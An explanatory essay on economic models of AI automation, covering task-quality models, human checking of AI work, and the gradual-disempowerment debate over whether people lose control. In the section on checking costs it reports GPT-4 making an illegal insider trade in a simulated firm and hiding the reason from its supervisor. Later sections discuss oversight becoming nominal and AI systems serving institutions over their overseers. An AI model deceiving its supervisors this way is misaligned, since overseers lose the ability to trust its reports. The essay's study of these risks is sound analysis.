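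Censuses record people's occupations but not who makes decisions, so most figures for the share of decisions people make come from a few companies, trials and court cases in which somebody happened to keep records.

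## Economic models of the tasks left to people

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested that if AI does 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. Gans points out in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that lawyers whose jobs are 90% automated might instead have less work, so firms would need fewer of them. Economists have built models of when the remaining human work gains value and when it stops gaining value.

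### When task qualities multiply

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal called an O-ring failed. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after the seal. In this theory, one badly done task can ruin a product however well people do the others. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the theory to a single worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. The worker's output is the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together.

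Suppose a lawyer reviews documents and plans the case. The quality of each task equals the share of the day spent on it, and output is the product of the two qualities. Splitting the day evenly gives an output of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine reviews the documents with a quality of 0.6, the lawyer can plan all day, which raises the quality of planning to 1 and output to 0.6. Using machines of that quality for both tasks would produce only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the firm keeps the lawyer.

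| Quality of each machine | Person and one machine | Two machines | What the person adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

A machine of quality 0.3 reviews documents worse than the lawyer did, yet output still rises from 0.25 to 0.30 because the lawyer has more time to plan. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the general formula. If machines of quality θ do k of a job's n tasks and the person divides the day among the rest, then

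output = θ^k × (1/(n − k))^(n − k)

Automation raises output if this is more than (1/n)^n, which is what the person would produce alone.

At a machine quality of 0.9, the lawyer raises output from 0.81 to 0.90, or by 11%. The firm keeps the lawyer only if that increase is worth more than the lawyer's wage minus the cost of a second machine. The increase is worth $11,000 a year if two machines alone would produce $100,000, but $1.1 million if they would produce $10 million. Firms therefore have a reason to keep people longest in their most valuable decisions. But the example assumes that a person who concentrates on one task does it perfectly. If the lawyer's best work had a quality of only 0.85, two machines of quality 0.9 would produce more than the lawyer and one machine.

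The table also assumes that a machine for planning exists. Without one, losing the lawyer would eliminate the firm's entire output, which is 0.6 with the first document machine and 0.9 with a better one. A better machine for one task makes the lawyer more valuable as long as no machine can do the other. Gans warns that the effect on wages is harder to predict once full automation becomes credible, because the firm then has an alternative to the worker.

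Firms also have more reason to automate a worker's last task than the ones before it. Imas imagines that automating a task costs $10 million. A firm that automates one of a worker's 20 tasks still has to pay the worker, but a firm that automates the only task left saves the whole wage. Imas therefore worries more about lorry drivers, whose job is mostly driving, than about management consultants, although AI can already help with far more of a consultant's tasks. Gans and Goldfarb add that firms may automate several tasks at once even when machines improve smoothly, because automating one task changes the return from automating the others.

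### Evidence and limits

Older kinds of automation made some of the tasks left to people more valuable. As machines took over more of the weaving in the nineteenth century, each weaver looked after more looms, so a slow or careless weaver held up more production. *The Remainder Effect* (Bessen, Denk and Meng, 2022) attributes about a quarter of the fall in labour per yard of cloth to better work by the weavers rather than to new inventions. Weavers' real pay rose substantially.

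Bessen and colleagues found something similar in modern job advertisements. Firms that sharply increased their hiring of software developers, a sign that they were building their own systems, then asked for more skills and offered higher pay, whether or not the job required a degree. But they also seemed to need fewer people in manual jobs. Neither the looms nor this software could do the tasks left to people, so the evidence covers only the stage of automation at which human work gains value.

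The model probably overstates how much people accomplish with the time they save. A lawyer who already plans a case well in half a day might gain little from a second half-day of planning. Another difficulty, which the economists Andrey Fradkin and Seth Benzell discuss in *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*, is that people can't always convert one ability into another. If height stopped mattering in basketball, tall players would not become more agile. Fradkin and Benzell think the multiplicative logic fits one person's job well but a whole economy less well, because over time firms can find other ways to make a product.

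Automation also has to save time for the person who does the remaining work. In many law firms, junior lawyers review the documents and a senior one plans the case. A machine that reviews documents would then give the senior lawyer no extra time and leave the juniors with little to do. Gans (2026) shows in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* that automation can preserve the top job in this way while eliminating the less expert one. The fall in hiring of young software developers would fit this pattern, if AI caused it.

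### Five steps and one check

In the O-ring model, either a person or a machine does each task. With AI agents, a person may instead check what the machine has done, and has to decide how often. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a job as a fixed sequence of steps. A worker can do a step by hand, or ask AI to do it and check the result, trying again until it succeeds. If each attempt takes t minutes to request and check and succeeds with probability q, the step takes t/q minutes on average. AI can also run several steps in a row, which the paper calls a chain, with a check only at the end:

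human time = minutes per final check ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Suppose AI prepares a market report in five steps: finding data, cleaning them, analysing them, drawing charts and writing the text. Checking each step takes 6 minutes, and checking only the finished report takes 10 minutes.

| Reliability of each step | Minutes if a person checks every step | Minutes with one final check |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 129 |
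| 76% | 39 | 39 |
| 90% | 33 | 17 |
| 99% | 30 | 11 |

At 60% reliability, all five steps succeed together only 8% of the time, so the worker would have to reject about a dozen reports before getting a good one. At 90% they succeed together 59% of the time, and a single check takes about half as long as five. The break-even point is about 76%. Better AI thus gives firms a reason to remove checkpoints, and the worker goes from approving five steps to approving one. (Demirer and colleagues assume that checking a whole chain takes no longer than checking its last step, so allowing ten minutes is the more cautious choice.)

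People can lose even the steps they do better than AI. Demirer and colleagues give this example, with all times in minutes:

| | By hand | By AI, with its own check | Reliability of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 25 | 26.3 | 95% |
| Step 2 | 6 | 11.7 | 30% |
| Step 3 | 8 | 4.4 | 90% |

If each step goes to the person or the AI, whichever is faster, the person does the first two and the task takes 35.4 minutes. If the AI runs all three steps and the person makes one 4-minute check at the end, the task takes 15.6 minutes on average, even though most attempts fail. The AI is bad at the second step, but a person who did that step by hand would interrupt the sequence of AI steps and would also have to do or check the first step separately.

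The order of the steps matters for the same reason. A lecturer can hand over research, slides and examples to AI together, because they all come before the lecture. A tutor does similar work in short bursts between a student's questions, which makes it harder to delegate. Improvements in AI may therefore leave the human steps unchanged for a while and then remove several at once, when it becomes worthwhile to delegate a longer chain of steps.

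The model's most important assumption is that the person always recognises a failure at the final check. Real errors can go unnoticed, as the faulty formula in JP Morgan's spreadsheet did. If each step is 90% reliable and the person reading the market reports misses half of the faulty ones, about a quarter of the reports that pass will contain an error. A final check also comes too late for choices that aren't errors, such as which competitors to leave out of the analysis.

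Demirer and colleagues tested their theory on documented business processes and on task lists for American occupations. People used AI for consecutive steps more often than would happen by chance, and among similar steps, those next to steps involving AI were more likely to involve it too. Practitioners had put the business processes in order, but a language model had to order the occupational tasks. The results fit the theory, but they only show where people use AI, so they don't establish whether people have stopped checking the steps in between.

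### Prediction and judgement

Some economists expect people to keep a particular part of each decision. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, treat AI as a way to make better predictions, and use "judgement" to mean working out how good or bad each possible result would be. Suppose that evacuating a town costs $10 million and failing to evacuate before a hurricane hits costs $200 million. Evacuation is worthwhile if

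probability of a hit × $200 million > $10 million

that is, if the probability is above 5%. A model can supply the probability. Somebody still has to decide what the deaths and damage would amount to, and at $400 million the threshold falls to 2.5%.

Better prediction can make judgement more useful. If every forecast gave the town a 10% chance of a hit, officials would make the same choice each time and gain nothing from thinking about particular storms. Considering what each storm would do becomes useful once forecasts differ between storms. Agrawal and colleagues show that prediction and judgement are complements as long as judgement isn't too difficult. But when a decision involves many possible situations, the effect of better prediction on the value of judgement depends heavily on whether it lets a machine decide on its own.

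Dividing work between prediction and judgement can leave people setting the rules, as Freddie Mac's lending worksheet shows. The points for each loan were a prediction of default, and the limit of 15 points set how much risk the company would accept. People made that judgement once, and a computer could then apply it to any number of loans.

In criminal courts, judges apply judgement to individual cases. According to *Man and machine* (2026), software estimates the risk a defendant poses from recorded facts such as age, charges and criminal history. A judge can also notice things missing from the record, such as remorse, and may weigh aims other than prediction, such as deterrence and retribution. But tiredness and a defendant's manner can also sway a judge, so some of what looks like judgement is error.

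Machines can probably learn much of this judgement. If officials repeatedly evacuate at a 6% risk but not at 4%, a machine can infer from their choices a threshold of about 5%, even if the officials could never have stated it. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which people's work on a task builds up the data that later lets a machine take it over. Under some conditions, machines in the model eventually do every task. People who exercise judgement may therefore be producing the data that machines need to replace them.

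Past choices are a poor guide when they were bad, as many underwriters' decisions were, because a machine that copies them will repeat the mistakes. They are also a poor guide in new situations, where nobody has yet decided what matters. People can still decide that first, but they may need to do so only once.

Even a machine that could perfectly predict a judge's decisions would have no authority to sentence anyone. This lack of authority protects human judgement better than any limit on what machines can do, but it depends on laws that people can change.

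### From multiplying to adding

All these models concern particular jobs or decisions. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what would happen to a whole economy if computers could do all valuable work, including physical work through machines. Restrepo calls this artificial general intelligence, or AGI, and divides work into two kinds:

- **Bottleneck work** has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. If it doesn't, its value rises without limit. Restrepo's possible examples include producing food and energy, science, security and decision making.
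- **Supplementary work** can stay at the same level while the economy grows, without becoming extremely expensive. The examples include crafts, hospitality, customer support and the work of courts.

Restrepo proves that, as computing power grows, computers eventually take part in all bottleneck work. The number of people is limited, so any bottleneck work that depended on them alone would hold back everything else. People may still do bottleneck work alongside computers, and some supplementary work may remain entirely human. Examples of which work is bottleneck and which is supplementary are only illustrative. Courts, for instance, are hard to classify because firms rely on them to enforce contracts.

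In lecture slides, Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, explains the change with two equations. Before AGI, human work multiplies the value of computing. In a simple version, output is √(computing power × labour), so four times as much computing power doubles output and also doubles wages. After AGI, human work only adds to what computers produce:

output = A × (computing power + computing power needed to replace the workers)

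where A is the value of one unit of computing power. A worker then earns the value of the computing power that they save. Suppose replacing each of 100 workers would take 10 units, and each unit is worth $10,000 a year. Each worker earns $100,000, however much computing power the economy has.

| Units of computing power | Output | Total wages | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $20 million | $10 million | 50% |
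| 9,000 | $100 million | $10 million | 10% |
| 99,000 | $1 billion | $10 million | 1% |

Wages hold steady while labour's share of income tends towards zero. People's share of decisions would also tend towards zero. If decision making is a bottleneck, it has to expand with the economy. Then, even if all 100 workers made decisions for a living, their share of that work would fall from half to a hundredth without anyone losing a job or taking a pay cut.

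Restrepo also argues that total wages would be higher than before AGI. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to, so if they work in the new economy instead, they must be producing at least as much there. This result applies to workers as a group, and individual workers may still lose, especially when a computer takes over the last task their skill was needed for. Their wages drop suddenly if progress in AI limits automation, but adjust gradually if computing power is the limit.

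In a published reply, *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) consider the gain for workers much less certain, because Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no automation, whereas today's workers already benefit from a good deal of it. A zone without AGI would also have to compete with the AGI economy for land and materials. Restrepo answers that the combined income from wages and such resources would still rise, but this helps only workers who own some of those resources.

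### If one essential task stays human

The result reverses if some essential tasks always require people. Autor's slides describe a model by Jones and Tonetti in which labour's share of income then tends towards 100%, because machines make everything else so cheap that nearly all spending goes to the human tasks. Those tasks also limit growth. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, and in one version of the model, making it infinitely productive would raise total output by only about 2%.

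Much therefore depends on whether such tasks exist. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that human labour would remain important if no amount of computing power could automate one essential physical task. Thompson and colleagues suggest sport as a candidate, since people value it partly because human athletes struggle and succeed. But they concede that growth could continue without automating such work, so athletes might keep their jobs without much influence on the economy. Restrepo expects that enough computing power would make up for a missing human touch in most cases, and asks whether parents would refuse far better treatment for a sick child because a machine provides it.

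In decision-making, the most plausible essential human task is one that the law reserves for people. But if their oversight is nominal, they could formally be a bottleneck and earn high wages without changing any decisions.

### How much computing power the result needs

Restrepo assumes that computing power is finite at any moment but grows without limit. He estimates current capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On those figures, eight billion brains would perform between 80,000 and 8 million times as many operations as all computers. If replacing people took as much computing as their brains do, capacity would have to double every year for 16 to 23 years before labour's share fell to half. This is a rough guide, since AI may need much more or much less computing than a brain for the same work.

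Thompson and colleagues doubt that such growth will continue. The price of a given amount of microprocessor performance fell by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004, but only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. Specialised AI chips have kept improving for longer, though they face the same physical limits. However, better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have.

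Algorithms also directly affect wages in Restrepo's model, where workers earn the value of the computing power they save. An algorithm that halves the computing needed for one group's tasks, and changes little else, roughly halves what that group can earn.

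## The argument for gradual displacement, and the replies

In Restrepo's model, people keep their wages while their share of the economy shrinks towards zero. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people in that position would not keep their influence for long. In their account, people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as machines replace them in each role, even if no AI seeks power.

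### Why it matters that institutions need people

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies and governments serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people's work.
2. Competition rewards firms and states that replace people once AI does the work better or more cheaply.
3. Institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them, and people have less power to make them do so.
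4. A loss in one area spreads to others, because money can buy political influence and governments can redirect money.
5. People therefore end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and can't regain that ability.

Consumer spending is about 70% of US GDP, and pay for work is about 60%. Firms mostly sell to people who earn their money by working for firms. Governments likewise depend on workers' taxes, and on soldiers and officials who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues cite oil states as evidence of what happens when this dependence weakens. Rulers there can pay the army and the elite without taxing the public, and citizens take less part in politics. The evidence is suggestive, but Norway has a large oil income and is still a democracy. It was a democracy before it found oil, so institutions that people built while the state depended on them may survive after that dependence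 ends.

Competition favours AI for several reasons besides skill. A firm can copy a trained system for the cost of computing, whereas each new employee takes years to train. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow minimum-wage and safety rules for people but not for software. And if students and firms expect AI to take over a skill, they stop investing in that skill, and AI replaces people sooner. But competition doesn't remove people where a rule requires them, which is why airlines still fly with two pilots even though they compete fiercely.

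### Would firms stop needing people?

In an account of bank tellers, Oks predicted large job losses once companies reorganize around AI, yet is not very worried about employment. In an essay quoted at length in *Don’t trust the robots, even if they won’t steal your job*, Oks argues that comparative advantage can keep people useful even if AI is better at every task. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* explains the idea with a master and an apprentice. The master is better at everything, including winding bobbins, but the apprentice should still wind them because the master's time is worth more elsewhere.

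Suppose an hour of computing can produce either 100 contracts or 10 designs, while a person can produce 2 contracts or 1 design in an hour. Each design means 10 fewer contracts if the machine makes it but only 2 fewer if the person does, so the person should make designs, each of which saves six minutes of computing. If an hour of computing costs $100, the person's hour is worth up to $10. If the price of computing falls to $10 an hour, the person's hour is worth up to $1.

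Comparative advantage therefore gives people something useful to do, but not necessarily a living wage. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* similarly replies to Oks that people can stay employed while the labour market gets worse for them. A comment on *AGI will not make labor worthless* goes further, arguing that if machines can replace people completely at a lower cost, spending the resources that keep people alive on running more machines would be more efficient. That may be true, but people who own those resources don't have to give them up. Their position would then depend on property and law, not on their usefulness.

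Oks also proposes testing whether adding a person to AI's work improves the result. This is a test for synergy, which the teams in Vaccaro and colleagues' studies lacked on average. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that people's work will influence anything important, even if they are all busy.

Customers may also keep paying for human service, perhaps from a nurse, a priest or a musician, even when a machine is cheaper. This preference could keep many people in work, but it would do much less to preserve human influence over decisions such as where to build power stations. It would protect influence only where people want a human to make the decision, as many might want of a judge.

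### A smaller share, or less to live on

Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a shrinking human share of the economy, like the one in Restrepo's model. Everyone may live better than before, but people direct a much smaller part of the economy.

Relative disempowerment follows fairly directly if machines do most of the work and control the income from it. Absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, also depends on prices, ownership and what governments do. It could happen if, for example, AI-run firms outbid people for land and energy. If people's income doubles but the price of food and housing triples, they can afford less of both. Markets might also stop maintaining supply chains that only people use.

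Rising wages would not refute either version. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages grow during the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete. This makes the thesis hard to test, and a commenter in the Alignment Forum discussion of *Gradual disempowerment* asks for more concrete scenarios and empirical claims.

A falling human share of decisions is better evidence of displacement than wages are, but it isn't always a loss. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that people who have AI write all their code aren't necessarily disempowered. In *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, Collins (2026) feels the same tension because research since the 1950s has shown that statistical predictions can beat human judgement. When automation replaced telephone operators, callers gained control of their calls. A falling human share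 is a loss when people can no longer change outcomes they dislike.

### Owners and voters who don't work

The main economic reply, from Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), is that everyone might have income and influence without working, as shareholders and pensioners already do. Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, notes that people own the capital today. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to owners, who can have AI invest it for them. If the systems do earn wages, firms can quickly make more of them, so competition would push wages down to the cost of running the machines. Governments could also tax those wages.

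Davidson accepts that most people might lose a great deal of influence to a small number of owners, executives and officials. The disagreement is over whether those few would lose influence too. If AI does what its owners want, Davidson considers their loss of influence about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

In the comments on Davidson's post, Kulveit replies that owning something is worth little unless a state enforces the owner's rights. Income can also arrive in somebody's name without giving them any say. For example, Britain's tax authority still collects money for "His Majesty", though the monarchy long ago lost control over how much is raised and how it is spent. Another participant adds that a worker who loses their savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses a pension may go hungry. A single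 theft or change in the law could therefore do permanent damage to people who can't earn the money back.

Davidson suggests that a government could give everyone capital once, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. People would then not depend on a new payment each year, but they would still depend on every later government leaving the law alone, so they would need to keep their political power to protect their shares. Pensioners offer some hope, since they vote in large numbers and governments are careful with their pensions. The comparison may not hold, though, because those governments still need everyone else's work.

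David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, offers a historical parallel in an interview with Wiblin (2025), *David Duvenaud on why ‘aligned AI’ could still kill democracy*. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet most of the new wealth went to others. Kings also became figureheads. A reader of Davidson's post objects that English kings did not lose power quietly, since one was executed and another deposed. The aristocrats are the better parallel, but many of them stayed rich for generations, so their history is better evidence of relative loss than of absolute loss.

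### Would people see it coming?

If the change is gradual, people should have time to notice and resist it. Davidson argues that they will understand the problem far better once it begins and will have powerful AI to help them. The leaders of a few countries and AI companies would have strong selfish reasons not to lose control, and there are few enough of them to make a deal.

Kulveit's side gives three reasons for doubt. First, leaders already choose bad advisers, so they might not listen to honest ones. Second, some leaders might knowingly accept a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years and AI takes over afterwards. Anyone who refused would fall behind those who accepted. Third, a ministry's AI might serve the ministry rather than the minister. Davidson asks why the minister wouldn't change the AI's goals, and nobody in the exchange gives a detailed answer.

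The history of automation supports both sides. Pilots, an organised group with jobs to defend, have so far helped keep a second pilot in the cockpit, whereas managers at the software company that doubled its output could see human review declining and reduced it further. Each person has only a little influence over an economy, so few have a strong personal reason to defend it until they have lost much of it.

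Davidson also questions whether people should resist at all. People are selfish and make mistakes, and refusing to hand decisions to better-motivated and more competent AI could be a grave error. This argument is persuasive if there is a way to check that the AI is better.

### When checking costs more than doing

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that checking will become the scarce resource in an economy of AI agents. Their model compares two costs for each task:

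cost of automating = difficulty of the task ÷ (computing power × knowledge)

cost of checking = wage of the checker × time until the result is known ÷ experience of the checker

More computing power and data keep lowering the cost of automating. The cost of checking depends on human time and experience, which grow slowly if at all. Firms automate a task when doing so costs less than a person's wage, and can afford to check it when the cost of checking is below some budget. This gives four kinds of task:

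| | Checking is affordable | Checking is too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | "Safe industrial zone": machines work and people check | "Runaway risk zone": machines work and nobody checks |
| Expensive to automate | "Human artisan zone": people work and others can check | "Pure tacit zone": people work on trust |

Suppose a checker earns $100 an hour and has an experience score of 5. If an error in a program shows up within an hour, checking costs $100 × 1 ÷ 5 = $20. If an investment takes five years, or about 10,000 working hours, to succeed or fail, the same formula gives $200,000. Catalini and colleagues count the whole delay, even though nobody watches the investment all that time, because an error can do damage until somebody finds it and the person who approved the investment remains responsible for it.

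The formula may overstate the risk of AI, because a human investor's decision takes just as long to prove right or wrong. Firms have always let people make decisions that nobody could check. The fair comparison is with those people, such as Freddie Mac's underwriters, who did little better than chance for years before anyone tested them.

A particular weakness of machines, though, is that training rewards them for measurable results. In a simulated trading firm in 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 made an illegal trade on inside information and then hid the reason from its supervisor, although nobody had told it to deceive. That model is long out of date, but the problem remains, because a trader's honesty is much harder to measure than profit.

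A firm may skip a check even when the check would benefit society. Suppose a check costs $50 and always catches a mistake. One decision in a hundred contains a mistake, which does $20,000 of damage, but the firm pays only $2,000 of that. On average, the check prevents $200 of damage but saves the firm only $20, which is less than the check costs. As AI does more work, the unchecked part grows quickly. If people check 60 of every 100 units of AI work and a tenth of the rest isn't what anyone wanted, there are 4 bad units. If AI's output rises to 1,000 units and people still check only 60, there are 94.

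One remedy is to make firms liable for the damage. If the firm in the example had to pay for all of it, the check would save it $200, so it would pay the $50. Catalini and colleagues expect companies that can insure and stand behind AI's work to become very valuable. Liability gives firms a reason to prevent damage, but they will use people to do so only while people are good at it. Liability also works badly when the damage appears decades later or when nobody can trace it to a decision.

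Firms might instead have one AI check another. This works well if the two make different mistakes. If the first makes 1,000 errors and the second catches 90% of them, 100 remain. If the second tends to miss the same errors as the first and catches only 20%, 800 remain, and the firm may trust the output more because a second system checked it.

### Fewer beginners, and experts who train their replacements

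Catalini and colleagues also argue that having people check AI's work can't last, because it uses up the experience it depends on. They call one cause the "missing junior loop": like Bainbridge's automated plants, firms that automate routine work stop producing people who can check it. In a simple version of their model,

yearly change in experience = routine work + practice − (rate of forgetting × experience)

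Suppose routine work adds 1 unit of experience a year and experience fades by 10% a year, so that it settles at 10 units. If AI takes over 60% of the routine work and nothing replaces it, experience falls towards 4 and checking becomes 2.5 times as expensive. The fall is slow, and experience is still about 6.2 after ten years. A firm that stops hiring beginners saves their wages immediately, but the cost comes years later. Part of it falls on other firms that would have hired those workers, so no firm has much reason to train people for the whole industry.

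The decline in young workers' employment in exposed occupations fits this account, but its cause is uncertain. Simulated practice could also replace routine work as training. Airline pilots learn to handle engine failures in simulators because they almost never meet one in service, and AI could generate realistic practice for lawyers or engineers. Catalini and colleagues favour this approach but see a limit, since a machine could learn any task that a simulator reproduces perfectly. A simulator can be imperfect and still teach people, as flight simulators do. Somebody would still have to pay for the practice, whereas routine work used to cover its own cost.

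The other cause is the "codifier's curse". As in *Data-Driven Automation*, people's work produces the data that later allows AI to replace them, for example when a lawyer corrects a contract that AI drafted. Experts might all be better off if they all refused to provide this data, but if one refuses, another will be paid to provide it.

These two problems partly offset each other. If experts pass their knowledge to machines, the machines need less checking and a shortage of experts matters less. The danger arises when the knowledge doesn't transfer but firms use the machines anyway. This is likely to involve decisions whose results take a long time to appear, because people and machines get few corrections to learn from.

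### Proofs that need no human reader

Mathematics in 2026 is the clearest exception to the claim that checking can't keep up. A mathematician or an AI can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program then checks each step. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof, how brilliant it is, or whether it is 10,000 pages long. Checking it takes computing power but hardly any human time.

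This let AI progress very quickly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recounts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that models could barely solve high-school competition problems in 2024. In 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours, and a computer checked the proof.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, since a program can verify a valid proof of the wrong theorem. They also choose most of the problems. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. A correct proof also may not improve mathematicians' understanding, which Levin and Strogatz (2026), in *The Joy of Why*, include with storytelling and proof among the things mathematicians value in their work. New concepts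 are also much harder to judge than proofs. Grant Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, and Patel discussed in June 2026 how it can take a century to verify a conceptual breakthrough.

Catalini and colleagues have an answer to the example of proofs, but it weakens their claim. In their model, a check that a machine can do no longer counts as human checking and becomes part of the work that machines take over. Human checking then stays expensive partly by definition. What matters is how many important decisions will get a cheap mechanical check, and most business decisions seem far from having one:

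| Decision | What would show that it was wrong | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The checking program rejects a step | Seconds to hours |
| Loan | The borrower stops paying | Months to years |
| Hiring | The employee does badly, but the firm never sees how the people it rejected would have done | Months to years |
| Company strategy | Profits disappoint, though perhaps for other reasons | Years |
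| New mathematical concept | Later mathematicians find little use for it | Up to a century |

Lenders can check their software statistically because they make thousands of similar loans. A company that enters China does so once, its rivals react, and it never learns what would have happened if it had stayed out. Large employers could test hiring software by also hiring some applicants it rejects, but most would find that expensive.

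AI research is probably closer to writing proofs than to setting strategy. Patel argues that AI companies have little need for theory and care mainly about whether a new method trains better models, which they can measure. If so, AI could take over the decisions that determine its own progress before it takes over ordinary management.

### What firms let AI decide in 2026

Kulveit and colleagues say that firms may hand AI decisions about investment, hiring and suppliers. In 2025 they judged that people still guided most economic activity, while software made a small share of choices in areas such as trading, logistics and product recommendations. They propose tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount of money AI spends without supervision, neither of which appears in ordinary company accounts.

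The best records of AI allocating capital still come from mortgage and car lending. Software decides many loan applications and sometimes sets the interest rate, while people at the lender choose how much risk to accept.

According to Patel, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development work as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the 10% of researchers who used AI most were using over $7,000 worth of coding agents a day by the end of the summer, up from about $1,000 at the start. After three months inside Anthropic, METR concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year before, mostly because of AI.

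These figures measure who does the research, not who has authority over it. An AI that leads a project may choose the experiments while managers decide whether to fund the project and how much computing it gets. But if AI also writes the reports that managers use to make those decisions, the managers' authority could gradually become nominal. Anthropic is also measuring its own product, and an AI company is likely to be years ahead of an ordinary firm in using AI.

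Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Dwarkesh Patel that about a third of the computing capacity coming online in 2026 is for OpenAI and Anthropic. Decisions about computing affect a good deal of the economy, and people run both companies, so this supports Davidson's forecast of concentrated power more than the forecast that everyone will lose control.

There is much less evidence on pricing, hiring and purchasing outside these industries. Software has set airline fares and ranked job applicants for years, within limits that managers choose. Counting such systems would not show how often managers change the output. Company records could also be misleading. Catalini and colleagues cite Ethan Mollick's account of "secret cyborgs", employees who hide their use of AI at work from their managers. A purchasing manager might sign for a supplier that an AI chose, and the company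 would record a human decision. People still hold formal authority over these decisions almost everywhere, but this does not show how much they decide.

### Forecasts from one year to more than a decade

The speed of AI progress affects which of these arguments matter. Earlier in 2026, Patel thought superintelligence was probably at least most of a decade away. By November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Because such AI would speed up its own development, Patel expects it to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027.

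One reader objected that they used AI at work every day and saw no sign of this. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) concedes in reply that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive in ordinary jobs. The forecast depends on AI research being easier to automate than those jobs, and on automated research then removing the weakness.

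Specialists are just as divided. In a debate that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave a chance of around 20% that an intelligence explosion would produce AI that surpasses every human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50%. Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, doubts that better software alone can keep accelerating research when the amount of computing and real-world data is roughly fixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow a government could exist within a year if nobody slows development.

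If Patel or Kokotajlo is right, the loss of training posts would hardly have time to matter, because machines would overtake today's experts before those experts retired. But people would also have little time to notice that they were losing influence and respond, and this is the part of Davidson's reply that depends most on slow change. If Erdil's date is closer to correct, governments would have more than a decade to set rules on ownership, liability and oversight. Firms would also need experienced people throughout that decade, many of whom would have to start as beginners now.
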